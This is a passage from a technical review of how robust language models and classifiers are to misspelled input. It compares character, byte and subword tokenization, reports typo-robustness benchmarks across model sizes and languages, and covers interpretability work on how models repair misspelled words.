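Classifiers built on newer language models seem to tolerate random typos better than BERT did. With 10% of characters replaced, the larger Qwen2.5 model that Tao and colleagues fine-tuned on clean text classified 83% of reviews correctly, while Kumar and colleagues' BERT model had an F1 of 0.70 even after training on misspelled text. The two scores are only roughly comparable. Because Tao and colleagues used random errors, their results don't show how well the model would perform if a program tried every possible edit.

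Classifiers trained on clean text probably lose much of their accuracy because the misspelled input is unfamiliar, at least when only the order of the letters is wrong. On the Stanford reviews, Sperduti and Moreo's small BERT model scored 84.7% when trained on normal text and 85.8% when trained on fully sorted words. With only the inner letters sorted, it scored 78.5% at first and 84.2% after the longer training. A classifier can therefore judge these reviews almost as well without the original letter order, provided it was trained on text in the same form.

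## Character and byte models against subword models under equal training

CharacterBERT outperformed an ordinary BERT on misspelled clinical text in one of the few comparisons so far in which both models were trained on the same data. Most other comparisons, including Belinkov and Bisk's, used finished systems that differed in design and training text as well as input units.

Training can't be equal in every respect, because the same text is much longer in bytes than in subword tokens. *From Bytes to Ideas* (Videau, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, 2025) measured about 4.56 bytes per token in its mostly English training text. At that ratio, a byte-level model processes four to five times as many units as a subword model trained on the same text. If both models process the same number of units, the byte-level model is trained on less than a quarter as much text.

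### Translating German with characters or BPE

Heigold and colleagues avoided much of this problem. They trained two models on the same German–English sentence pairs, one reading BPE tokens and the other reading characters. In each model, a small recurrent network combined the pieces of each German word into one vector, so the rest of the model processed the same number of vectors either way. Both models produced English output as BPE tokens.

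For noise training, the researchers continued training each model on a mixture of German sentences: half were correct, a fifth had swapped letters, a fifth had randomly replaced letters, and a tenth had the inner letters of their words scrambled. The swap and replacement rates were 5% per character, at which replacements damage about a quarter of six-letter words. The table gives BLEU scores, and its last row shows results on a test with the same mixture.

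| Test text | BPE, clean-trained | Characters, clean-trained | BPE, noise-trained | Characters, noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 31.6 | 30.7 | 30.4 | 30.6 |
| swaps | 19.8 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.2 |
| replacements | 16.1 | 21.7 | 22.5 | 27.1 |
| scrambled inner letters | 3.6 | 5.4 | 9.4 | 20.0 |
| mixture | 21.9 | 21.1 | 25.6 | 28.5 |

The clean-trained character model beat the clean-trained BPE model by more than 5 points on swaps and replacements, and it matched the noise-trained BPE model on swaps. When both were trained on noisy text, the character model still led by more than 4 points on swaps and replacements. Its lead on scrambled text grew from 1.8 points to 10.6, presumably because it had learned to ignore the order of the letters.

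The clean-trained character model was 0.9 points behind on correct text. If losses grow in proportion to the share of misspelled words, the two clean-trained models should score equally at 3 to 4 misspelled words per 100. Michel and Neubig counted fewer in English Reddit comments, about two per 100. This may help explain why Rosales Núñez and colleagues, who also trained their systems on equal data, found no advantage for character-based models on French social media, although those models were also weaker overall.

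In the last row of the table, the clean-trained character model oddly scored 0.8 points lower than its BPE counterpart on the mixture, even though it did better on each kind of misspelling separately. A weighted average of the separate scores would give 25.2 for the character model and 23.3 for the BPE model, but they scored 21.1 and 21.9. For both noise-trained models, the weighted average is within 0.1 points of the mixture score.

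BLEU scores don't have to average this way, since long stretches of nonsense in some sentences can lower the score of the whole test set. The character model trained on clean text translated a scrambled sentence about a Mr Modi's journey to Japan as the fluent but nonsensical "Hear is a member of the United States of America", then repeated the country's name. The figure may also be a misprint. Either way, this one figure is weak evidence against character input.

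Noise training also had a drawback that hardly shows in the scores. The noise-trained character model translated Mr Modi's name as "Mr Prodi", even when the German sentence was spelled correctly. A model trained to ignore small spelling differences may replace a less familiar name with a more familiar one. This is a worse mistake than leaving a typo untranslated because the reader can't see it.

### Tagging words

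Heigold and colleagues ran a similar comparison on English morphological tagging. The BPE and character taggers behaved much alike, but the character tagger lost less accuracy when the test errors differed from the training errors. A smaller difference than in translation is unsurprising because the BPE tagger's vocabulary had only 2,000 pieces, compared with 50,000 in the translation models. A smaller vocabulary means shorter pieces, and the researchers point out that BPE approaches character input as the vocabulary shrinks.

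In tagging, training on one kind of error sometimes helped with another. Training the character tagger on swaps raised its accuracy on scrambled words by about 10 points but slightly lowered it on replaced letters. Training on replacements helped with both swaps and scrambles. A mixture of clean, scrambled, swapped and replaced text gave good results on all four. In German, the rate of replacements in training made little difference, as long as there were some.

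An older, non-neural tagger, which used whole words plus the beginnings and endings of rare words, was 5 to 10 points less accurate than the neural taggers on all the misspelled texts. So using a neural tagger mattered more here than choosing between characters and small BPE pieces.

These experiments did not test missing or extra letters. The researchers recommended taking the results "with a grain of salt" because the tests covered only a few idealised kinds of error.

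### CANINE and three subword encoders

Tao and colleagues compared CANINE, an encoder that reads characters, with the subword encoders BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. They used the same method to train all four as sentence-embedding models, then gave them the similarity test described earlier. With 10% of characters randomly replaced, CANINE kept 70% of its score on correct text, while the subword models kept 49% to 55%. With 10% of words deleted instead, all four kept 85% to 90%.

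The second result makes the first more convincing because it shows that CANINE isn't simply less sensitive to any change in its input. By the earlier formula for deleted words, the average subword model lost about as much as if every damaged word had been deleted, while CANINE lost as much as if about 24% of the words had been deleted. Since about 41% of five-letter words were damaged, CANINE still got roughly two-fifths as much value from a damaged word as from an intact one.

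The researchers present CANINE as a test of their explanation that broken tokens cause much of the harm. The result fits that explanation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the input unit, because the four models were pretrained differently and shared only the last stage of training. Each percentage is a share of that model's own score on clean text, so the percentages don't show which model gives the best ratings on misspelled text.

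### Fourteen models with different tokenizers

The closest thing to an equal comparison of current language models is *TokSuite*, by Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026). They trained fourteen models from scratch, each with the tokenizer of an existing model such as GPT-2, Llama-3.2 or Qwen-3. One used the tokenizer of ByT5, a byte-level model from Google, whose vocabulary has just 259 entries. All fourteen had the same design, with about a billion parameters excluding the token vectors. Training also started from the same random numbers, so a token that occurred in several vocabularies began with the same vector in each of those models.

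All the models trained on about 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi text. Because the researchers fixed the number of tokens, the model with ByT5's tokenizer trained on about 100 gigabytes of text, while the one with Gemma-2's tokenizer trained on 471. They considered this a smaller problem than the unequal numbers of training steps that equal text would have required. When they trained four of the models on equal amounts of text, the amount affected accuracy on questions without errors but did not explain the differences in robustness.

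The test starts from 40 simple questions, each an unfinished sentence, such as "The capital of France is", with several possible endings. The researchers chose questions that most of the models answered correctly. Native speakers then translated them and wrote altered versions by hand. The test also includes smaller sets of arithmetic and science questions.

Two groups of alterations matter most here. The first is spelling and grammar errors, including wrong vowels and consonants, phonetic spellings and common misspellings. The second, which the researchers call noise, includes typos, missing letters and spaces, letters in the wrong order, scanning errors and lookalike characters from other alphabets. People made these errors deliberately, so the altered versions fall between natural and synthetic misspellings.

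The table shows the relative drop in accuracy. TokenMonster has its own column because it was the most robust tokenizer overall.

| Alteration | Byte-level (ByT5) | TokenMonster | Range of the other 12 | Average of all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar, English | 4% | 8% | 5–18% | 11% |
| Spelling and grammar, other languages | 6% | 1% | 3–15% | 8% |
| Noise, English | 14% | 10% | 11–19% | 15% |
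| Noise, other languages | 18% | 18% | 18–25% | 21% |
| Accents and other marks, other languages | 44% | 33% | 34–55% | 44% |
| Unfamiliar keyboards and writing systems, other languages | 30% | 23% | 28–36% | 31% |
| Decorative Unicode letters, English | 53% | 51% | 11–61% | 53% |
| All categories | 22% | 17% | 22–27% | 24% |

The byte-level model did best on English spelling and grammar, but the model with Comma's ordinary subword tokenizer was only one point behind. On English noise, which includes the typos, the byte-level model was close to the average. Its advantage was a little clearer in the other languages, where it tied for first place. None of these leads is close to CANINE's lead of at least 15 points, but the tests are too different to compare directly, because replacing 10% of all characters damages far more words than a handwritten error in a short question.

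Reading bytes gave no advantage on decorative letters. A person can recognize a letter in a fancy typeface, but it has its own Unicode code, so its bytes differ from those of the plain letter. The tokenizer from XGLM, a multilingual model, limited the drop to 11% because it first converts such characters to plain letters. This conversion works with any input unit, but it prevents the model from representing or writing the decorative characters.

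Altıntaş and colleagues argue that the byte-level model is resilient because an error can't break its input into unfamiliar pieces, as it can with a subword tokenizer. Their example is the Turkish "gün sayısı" ("day count") with the space missing. Llama-3.2's tokenizer splits it into "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı", where "ns" joins the end of the first word to the beginning of the second.

This can't be the whole explanation, since TokenMonster did better overall with a vocabulary of 32,000 English word fragments. The researchers suggest that it benefits from consistency. Many tokenizers have one token for "hello" at the start of a text and another for "hello" after a space, but TokenMonster treats them alike. It also looks ahead before choosing a split. The researchers call this explanation speculative, and the tokenizers differ in so many ways that the experiment can't confirm it.

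TokenMonster's model was also less accurate on the unaltered questions, which makes its small drops harder to interpret, since a larger share of a weak model's correct answers are lucky guesses. Its accuracy rose by 7% on one group of non-English alterations that changed the forms of words. This rise seems more likely to come from chance or a weak starting score than from the questions being harder.

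Another limitation is the small number of distinct questions. Many of the benchmark's roughly 5,000 items are versions of the same 40 sentences, and a model that doesn't know the answer for one sentence will fail on every version of it. The researchers report that most of the differences they discuss are statistically significant, but gaps of one or two points in the table are too small to rank the tokenizers.

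They conclude that a tokenizer's design matters more for robustness than a model's size, though this conclusion is weakest for typos. When they trained models of three sizes with the same tokenizer, robustness stayed about the same across sizes on most alterations except noise.

### Models that read bytes but can't edit letters

If a byte-level model copes with misspellings because it sees the letters, it might also do well on other letter tasks. The CUTE benchmark tests such tasks by asking models to spell words and to insert, delete, replace or swap letters. Its input contains no misspellings, so it measures a different skill, but it shows whether information about letters remains available inside the model.

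Videau and colleagues tested AU-Net, which reads bytes, combines them into one vector per word, and runs most of its layers on those vectors. They compared a version with about 8 billion parameters to a BPE model of similar size trained on the same text. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Task | BPE model | AU-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Spell a word | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Join spelled-out letters into a word | 80.6% | 91.7% |
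| Say whether a word contains a letter (50% by guessing) | 66.7% | 59.8% |
| Delete a letter | 16.4% | 22.3% |
| Insert a letter | 9.6% | 7.8% |
| Replace a letter | 7.6% | 12.3% |
| Swap letters | 1.6% | 1.9% |

The BPE model can spell most words although it receives text as tokens rather than letters, so it must have learned how its tokens are spelled from the training text. AU-Net spells better, but it is nearly as bad at editing and worse at inserting a letter. Across all the letter tasks, including one not shown here, AU-Net averaged 42.7% and the BPE model averaged 39.3%.

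Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, trace this weakness to the two-level design. Two other recent byte-level models, the Byte Latent Transformer and Bolmo, have a similar structure, with one layer on bytes, then many layers on larger units and a few more on bytes at the end. The Byte Latent Transformer scored 54.1% on CUTE. Bolmo's developers made it by converting a subword model, which raised the CUTE score only from 72.9% to 78.6%.

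To test the design itself, they trained 24-layer models from scratch on 4 billion words of English. They then trained each one further, either on CUTE tasks alone or on ordinary text with 1% CUTE data mixed in. The first condition shows what a model can learn about letters when it trains only on those tasks, and the second shows whether it also learns this when most of the data is ordinary text. Speeds are relative to the model that uses bytes throughout.

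| Layers | CUTE tasks alone | CUTE as 1% of the text | Training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on bytes | 97.5% | 55.8% | 1.00 |
| Alternating, half on bytes and half on words | 95.9% | 43.1% | 1.51 |
| One on bytes, 18 on words, five on bytes | 92.0% | 17.8% | 2.04 |
| Subword tokens throughout | 46.4% | 33.1% | 3.21 |

The third model, which is most like Bolmo and the Byte Latent Transformer, could learn the tasks when trained only on them, but it did much worse than the subword model in ordinary text. Even the model that worked on bytes throughout swapped letters correctly only 25.3% of the time in ordinary text.

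A further experiment with smaller models tested which part of a transformer layer needs to work on bytes. *Attention* lets each position collect information from other positions, and a *feed-forward* step then processes each position separately. The researchers took a model with ten word-level layers in the middle and moved one of these two parts back to bytes. Trained on CUTE alone, the model scored 64.0% with attention on bytes and 1.4% with the feed-forward step on bytes. So the model has to be able to compare letters with one another in later layers, not just receive them as input.

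Subword models can also do well on these tasks when their tokens are small. Edman and Fraser cite an earlier finding that several large BPE models score close to 100% on the Amharic version of CUTE after a few examples, despite seeing very little Amharic in training. Their tokenizers probably contain no merges for the Amharic script, so the models read it byte by byte.

A model that edits letters poorly may still tolerate misspellings. Recognising "mneu" as "menu" requires similar vectors for both, while swapping two letters on request requires an exact record of their positions. Neither paper tests misspelled text, but Videau and colleagues report a result that comes closer. They translated text from several regional languages into English with AU-Net and the BPE model, both trained on mostly English data. Many words in these languages resemble words in a larger neighbouring language but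 are spelled differently.

| Source language | BPE model, BLEU | AU-Net, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 29.1 | 30.1 |
| Venetian | 19.8 | 25.4 |
| Spanish | 28.2 | 29.3 |
| Asturian | 24.0 | 28.6 |
| German | 34.4 | 33.9 |
| Luxembourgish | 11.4 | 14.7 |

AU-Net gained much more on the smaller language in each pair, so its advantage can't come only from being a slightly better model overall. It seems to recognise familiar words in unfamiliar spellings more often, an ability that also helps with misspelled text. However, regional spellings are more regular than typos, and a model can learn their patterns from the small amount of the language in its training text.

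### What the smaller units cost

Videau and colleagues estimate the training computation for each input unit as

*F* = 6*N* + 6*dLS*

where *N* is the number of parameters apart from the token vectors, *d* the length of the model's internal vectors, *L* the number of layers and *S* the number of units in a sequence. The second term is the cost of attention, which grows with the length of the sequence. Going from tokens to bytes multiplies the number of units by 4.56, so the first part of the total cost grows by the same factor. If the model is to look back over the same stretch of text, *S* also grows 4.56 times, and the total cost of attention grows by 4.56², or about 21 times.

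Their measurements show the drawback in practice. The first three models in the table trained on the same text, about 273 billion bytes. The last is the same BPE model trained on about six times as much text. HellaSwag tests everyday reasoning, and TQA tests factual knowledge.

| Model | Training computation (operations) | Bytes a second on each processor | HellaSwag | TQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
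| Transformer on bytes | 4 × 10²¹ | 47,000 | 63.0% | 21.4% |
| Transformer on BPE tokens | 0.7 × 10²¹ | 210,000 | 63.6% | 26.3% |
| AU-Net | 0.5 × 10²¹ | 225,000 | 64.2% | 20.4% |
| Transformer on BPE tokens, more text | 4 × 10²¹ | 210,000 | 70.2% | 37.2% |

When trained on equal amounts of text, the plain byte-level transformer needed almost six times as much computation as the BPE model and did no better on either test. With equal computation, it scored 7 points lower on HellaSwag and 16 points lower on TQA. A developer willing to use that much computation to tolerate misspellings would therefore need to compare the byte-level model with a BPE model trained on far more text. None of these experiments includes that comparison on misspelled input.

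AU-Net avoids the slowdown by combining bytes into words early on, but Edman and Fraser found that this step makes a model worse at handling letters. Their best compromise was to alternate byte and word layers. One version of this trained twice as fast as the model that used bytes throughout, but the subword model still trained 3.2 times as fast and produced text 3.6 times as fast.

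## Large language models and misspelled prompts

Because byte input takes more compute, most large language models use subword tokens, and a typo breaks up their input much as it did for the BPE translation systems of 2017. But these models are far larger, are trained on a much wider range of text (probably including many misspellings), and are mostly instruction-tuned. Such changes seemed to remove most of the problem for GPT-3.5 in translation, but tests on other tasks are less encouraging.

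### Scrambled words

*Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on DREAM, a reading comprehension test, with the letters within words scrambled. The table shows their accuracy. The last row is for text with letters substituted instead of reordered, so it shows how well the models do when they can't recover the words.

| Text | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| normal | 96.7% | 92.5% |
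| half of the words scrambled | 94.4% | 77.8% |
| scrambled, first and last letters kept | 96.4% | 83.9% |
| scrambled, first letter kept | 93.7% | 71.8% |
| every word fully scrambled | 87.4% | 45.6% |
| letters substituted | 46.5% | 26.1% |

The paper also reports how much of the gap between the first and last rows each model keeps. With every word fully scrambled, GPT-4 kept 82% of the gap and GPT-3.5 kept 29%. Both models read subword tokens, and full scrambling leaves few of those intact, so a strong enough model can still read text when most of its tokens are broken.

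GPT-4 did much worse on the arithmetic questions, where full scrambling lowered its accuracy from 76.1% to 45.7%. These percentages are consistent with a set of only 46 questions, so the size of the drop is a rough estimate.

According to Sperduti and Moreo, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a word's form matters more than its context for how well language models cope with scrambling. That fits GPT-4's better scores when the first and last letters stay in place. It also makes sense because the context in a fully scrambled text is scrambled too, so it can help only after the model has recognised some of the words.

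### Keyboard typos and model size

Zhao and colleagues used their keyboard typo generator, MulTypo, to test 18 open models with about 1 to 13 billion parameters. Nine were base models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families, and the other nine were their instruction-tuned versions. The tests covered logical inference, reading comprehension, general knowledge, mathematics and translation, in up to twelve languages. The researchers added typos to the test items but not to the instructions, at rates of 10, 40 and 70 typos per 100 words.

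Only the lowest of these rates is close to ordinary writing. The studies of typists suggested that they make errors in about 6% to 11% of five-letter words, and even in texts by learners of Czech, annotators corrected only 22% of tokens. The results at 40% and 70% therefore show how models fail on extremely damaged text, which few users will ever type.

The table shows how much a 10% typo rate lowered the average score of the instruction-tuned models. The drops in points are calculated from the relative drops and the scores with typos.

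| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (1, 4 and 12 billion) | 9.9% (2.4 points) | 5.7% (2.9) | 3.7% (2.3) |
| OLMo (1, 7 and 13 billion) | 9.5% (1.7 points) | 7.9% (2.5) | 4.3% (1.7) |
| Qwen (1.7, 4 and 8 billion) | 5.7% (1.7 points) | 8.2% (4.0) | 5.7% (2.9) |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that larger models are somewhat more robust to misspellings. In the Gemma and OLMo families, the relative drop in score is less than half as large for the biggest model as for the smallest, while Qwen shows no steady trend. However, the smallest and largest Gemma and OLMo models lost almost the same number of points, and the relative drop is smaller only because the larger models score much higher to begin with. Misspellings would therefore cause about as many additional failures per 100 tasks in the largest Gemma model as in the smallest.

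*LANTERN* (2026) also found no reliable link between model size and robustness to typos. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell steadily as the typo rate rose. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, showed no clear trend, which the paper attributes to the questions' difficulty. If a model mostly guesses on such questions, typos can't lower its accuracy much.

### Inference and mathematics

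Zhao and colleagues found that typos did the least harm on XNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A typo rate of 10% hardly changed the Qwen models' average. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, the Qwen models' accuracy fell from around 40% on correct text to around 27% at a typo rate of 70%, and the instruction-tuned Gemma models' accuracy fell from around 48% to 33% at a rate of 40%. The researchers infer that typos harm multi-step reasoning more than classification.

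Part of this contrast arises because guessing gets a third of the XNLI questions right but almost none of the mathematics problems. The table gives the scores of the Gemma model with 4 billion parameters in English, German, French and Hindi. The last column shows the share of its lead over guessing that the model lost between the lowest and the highest misspelling rate.

| Test | Guessing | 10% typos | 40% typos | 70% typos | Lead lost |
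|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (XNLI) | 33% | 55.8% | 49.3% | 43.2% | 56% |
| General knowledge (MMMLU) | 25% | 43.4% | 37.5% | 31.3% | 66% |
| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | 25% | 76.6% | 64.9% | 61.9% | 29% |
| Mathematics (MGSM) | about 0% | 53.8% | 42.7% | 38.8% | 28% |

Measured this way, mathematics held up better than inference. The comparison covers only one model and has no scores on correct text, so it misses any drop in scores between correct text and text with 10% typos. MulTypo also leaves numbers unchanged, which protects the most important words in a mathematics problem. Still, the results give reason to doubt that inference is as robust as it appears from its raw scores.

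The researchers repeated the test with Qwen models on 60 harder problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, in five languages. Accuracy again generally fell as the typo rate rose, and the larger models lost less accuracy. Each of the 60 problems is worth 1.7 percentage points, so small differences are weak evidence.

### More examples and instruction tuning

Solved examples in the prompt often help a model understand a task. Zhao and colleagues compared prompts with zero, one, three and five examples. For Gemma and Qwen, scores rose with up to three examples, but the gap between correct and misspelled text stayed about the same. The examples paired misspelled questions with correct answers, but they did not make the models better at reading misspellings.

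Instruction tuning raised scores overall, but typos often lowered the tuned models' scores by at least as many points as the base models'. In the *Broken Tokens?* experiments, instruction-tuned models answered oddly split requests fluently, while base models produced garbled text. Fluent answers can still be wrong, however, and a base model in those experiments repaired oddly split words almost as often as its tuned version. The two sets of results are consistent if tuning mainly teaches a model not to continue the style of a strange request, which would make its answers more readable without helping it work out what a misspelled word was.

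Zhao and colleagues suggest that tuning may even make models more vulnerable. Their evidence is weak because they compare drops in points, and a tuned model that starts with a higher score has more points to lose.

### Differences between languages

The next table shows the relative drops at a typo rate of 10% for the eight languages with the most tests. A minus sign means the score rose.

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
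|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Greek | −0.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

Zhao and colleagues write that English is consistently among the most robust languages, but for Qwen it came fifth of eight. The results are more consistent for Hindi, where all three model families lost more than in German and French, the two languages besides English in Latin script. The researchers attribute such differences to the amount of training text in each language and how familiar its script is.

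The tests also differed between languages. The Greek average leaves out mathematics and general knowledge, and the Bengali average leaves out XNLI, the test on which raw scores fell least. These differences may explain some of the contrast between the two languages.

Typos did less harm when the models translated from English than when they translated into it. The typos were in the source text, so this mostly means the models read misspelled English better than misspelled text in other languages. The difference was largest for languages such as Armenian and Georgian, which have their own scripts and relatively little text online.

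MulTypo doesn't cover Japanese, which people usually type by spelling out the pronunciation in Latin letters. A program called an *input method editor* then converts the letters into Japanese characters, which can turn a small typo into a large error. Someone who types "sanak" instead of "sanka" ("participation") may get two unrelated characters and a stray "k".

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026) simulated these errors in 384 multiple-choice questions and tested eleven models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters. They applied each error type to 10% of the characters or words it could affect.

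| Error | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 60.9% |
| two keystrokes swapped before conversion | 56.2% |
| one wrong keystroke before conversion | 54.2% |
| a different word with the same pronunciation | 60.5% |
| English word partly converted to Japanese script | 60.9% |
| wide versions of Latin letters and digits | 61.0% |

Typing errors made before conversion reduced accuracy the most, especially on short commonsense questions, where a wrong keystroke lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 73.0%. The three models that write out their reasoning before answering also lost 5 to 10 points from these errors.

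Mibayashi and Ohshima think the other errors did little harm because the surrounding text usually made the meaning clear. A simpler explanation is that these errors changed much less text. The homophones came from a fixed list of word sets, and the last two error types affect only Latin letters and digits, which many Japanese questions don't contain. On the commonsense questions, several models scored the same with these errors as without them. The scores are also somewhat noisy. One model's accuracy rose from 70.3% to 74.0% with wide letters and digits, which almost certainly didn't make the questions easier.

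### Reasoning under typos

In 2024, Gan and colleagues tested how deliberately chosen typos affect reasoning. According to Mibayashi and Ohshima, a few were enough to lower performance substantially. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used random errors instead. In 10% of the words, they either replaced one character with one from a neighbouring key or swapped two neighbouring characters. For comparison, they also inserted fillers such as "um", which lengthen the prompt without damaging any words. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, the English test on which MGSM is based.

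| Model | Correct text | Neighbouring key | Swap | Fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4% | 72.9% | 58.6% | 80.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.8% | 51.8% | 42.0% | 70.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 27.6% | 20.1% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.5% | 70.6% | 56.9% | 84.0% |

On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the same swaps cost these models only 5 to 9 points.

The drops in mathematics are far larger than those MulTypo caused at the same rate, partly because Zhu and colleagues also altered numbers. If "48" becomes "84", a model that correctly solves the problem as written is marked wrong. Among questions that the models answered correctly when the prompt had no typos, swaps made the answer wrong in 77% of cases if they hit a number and in 33% if they didn't. Part of the loss therefore does not come from misreading words, though 33% is still high.

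The paper's results for the Llama model are also inconsistent. In the main experiment, swaps lowered accuracy by 28 points and neighbouring-key errors lowered it by 18. In a separate test on 500 GSM8K questions, with the same share of altered words, swaps lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, from 69.4% to 68.2%, and neighbouring-key errors lowered it by 5.2 points, to 64.2%. Random variation can't explain the difference between the two experiments, so it is hard to say how fragile the model is.

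In a more convincing experiment, Zhu and colleagues took mathematics problems to which other researchers had added an irrelevant sentence, and swapped letters either in the relevant part of a problem or in an irrelevant passage of the same length. Accuracy fell by 21.0 points when the typos were in the relevant part and by 2.5 points when they were in the irrelevant passage. As with the classifiers that depended on a word like "superb", the harm depends on whether the missing information can be recovered from the rest of the text.

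### How a model might repair a word

To correctly answer a question containing a misspelled word, a model must connect that word with what it learned about the correctly spelled one. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work on how this might happen. In *From Tokens to Words* (2024), Kaplan and colleagues found layers that combine a word's tokens into a single vector and can recover the original word when the tokenizer has split it differently. Other researchers attribute this process of combining tokens to a model's early layers. However, Kaplan and colleagues studied isolated words, so their results don't show how a model uses the rest of the sentence.

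Tsuji and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that respond to typos in context. They gave Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models a definition, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word ("cygnet"). They used only definitions for which each model could give the right word, then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important word, as in "a youneg swan".

This typo also splits "young" into two tokens. To separate the two effects, the researchers prepared a third version with the correct spelling but equally many tokens, such as "y" and "oung". They then scored each *neuron*, one of the many small units inside the feed-forward layers, by

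Δ = *s*(typo) − max(*s*(correct), *s*(split))

where *s* is the neuron's average activity on each version. A high score means that the neuron is more active with a typo than with either correct spelling. Tsuji and colleagues called the top 0.5% "typo neurons". All the models had many of them in the middle layers, which combine information from the whole sentence. Gemma 2 also had many in its early layers, and the other two families had many in their late layers.

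Activity alone can't show whether a neuron corrects the typo or is merely affected by it. The researchers therefore switched off the typo neurons and, in a separate control test, the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives accuracy on correctly spelled and misspelled definitions.

| Gemma 2 model | All neurons: correct / misspelled | Without random neurons | Without typo neurons |
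|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 100% / 86% | 98% / 87% | 84% / 73% |
| 9 billion | 100% / 93% | 99% / 96% | 93% / 90% |
| 27 billion | 100% / 95% | 98% / 94% | 96% / 91% |

The typo neurons matter at least as much for correct text as for misspelled text. Switching them off lowered the smallest model's score by 16 points on correct definitions and 13 on misspelled ones. Tsuji and colleagues suggest that these neurons also process grammar and word structure. These drops are evidence against a separate repair mechanism, at least among the neurons that this method finds.

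They did the same with *attention heads*, the separate units that carry out attention within a layer. The heads that changed most with a typo spread their attention more widely over the sentence. In the largest Gemma model, switching off 22 of these heads lowered accuracy on misspelled definitions from 95% to 67%, but switching off 22 random heads lowered it to 33%, so these heads seem to be less important than most others in a large model. In the smallest model, they mattered slightly more than random ones.

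Zhu and colleagues found that the broken pieces of a misspelled word often get more of the model's attention than their share of the prompt would suggest. To test whether this causes the errors, they ran the model on 100 misspelled GSM8K questions and replaced its attention pattern, its token vectors, or both with those from the correctly spelled text. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy each replacement recovered. Negative values mean that accuracy fell further.

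| Restored | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | −41% | −25% | −59% | −164% |
| Token vectors | +56% | +25% | −27% | +21% |
| Both | +71% | +54% | +45% | −50% |

Directing the model's attention to the right places didn't help while the tokens there were still wrong, and weakening attention to unusual tokens lowered accuracy by up to 31 points. Both results suggest that the model needs to attend to the pieces of a misspelled word to work out what the word is, so the extra attention that misspellings cause probably also helps the model recover the word.

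Zhu and colleagues conclude that neither change is enough on its own. For Llama this isn't clear, because the 95% confidence intervals for token vectors alone (24% to 88%) and for both changes (41% to 103%) overlap widely. The Qwen figures look extreme because typos had lowered that model's score by only 14 points, so a further loss of 50% of that drop is about seven questions.

The number of broken tokens doesn't predict the loss of accuracy well either. In a test of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, simulated scanning errors broke up more tokens than swapped letters did but reduced accuracy less. Accuracy on GSM8K was 95% on correct text, 91% with the scanning errors and 79% with the swaps. The researchers think the model had already learned the pieces that the scanning errors produced.

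### Asking a model to correct the prompt

If a language model can repair words internally, correcting the prompt before answering might also help. Zhu and colleagues tested this with the smaller Llama model on 100 questions each from BoolQ and GSM8K. With neighbouring-key typos, correcting the prompt first recovered half of the lost accuracy on GSM8K. But it lowered accuracy on BoolQ from 73% to 13%, because the model rewrote parts of the passage it needed to answer. Random yes-or-no answers would score about 50%, so in most cases the model probably gave no usable answer.

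Warning the model that the text might contain typos made results worse on both tests for both kinds of typo. An ordinary spell checker recovered 30% of the loss from neighbouring-key typos on BoolQ and 13% on GSM8K, but it lowered accuracy further when the typos were swaps. Correcting the text with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model eliminated the loss from neighbouring-key typos on BoolQ but didn't improve the other three scores. None of these methods can restore a changed number, since nothing in the text shows that it is wrong.

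### The strongest systems

Most of these results come from open models with at most 20 billion parameters, so they don't establish how the strongest systems behave. Zhu and colleagues also tested two OpenAI models. They ran GPT-5.4 with and without its reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering. The scores are averages over BoolQ, GSM8K and two tests of everyday reasoning, with 10% of words altered.

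| Model | Correct text | Neighbouring key | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 without reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |

The OpenAI models were clearly more robust to swaps than the open models. Surprisingly, GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy with reasoning than without it. These tests used only 100 questions from each benchmark, and the two modes differed by about 23 answers out of 400 on neighbouring-key typos. This suggests a real difference but would need a larger test to confirm.

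The losses are also hard to reconcile with the older results on scrambled text. GPT-4 lost only 2.3 points when half of the words in its reading test were scrambled, but the newer GPT-5.4 lost 5 to 15 points when a tenth of the words had one wrong or misplaced character. The tests are different, and altered numbers in the questions could explain part of the gap, because a model that reasons carefully may be more likely to solve the altered problem as written. Separate scores for questions with and without altered numbers would show how large this effect is.

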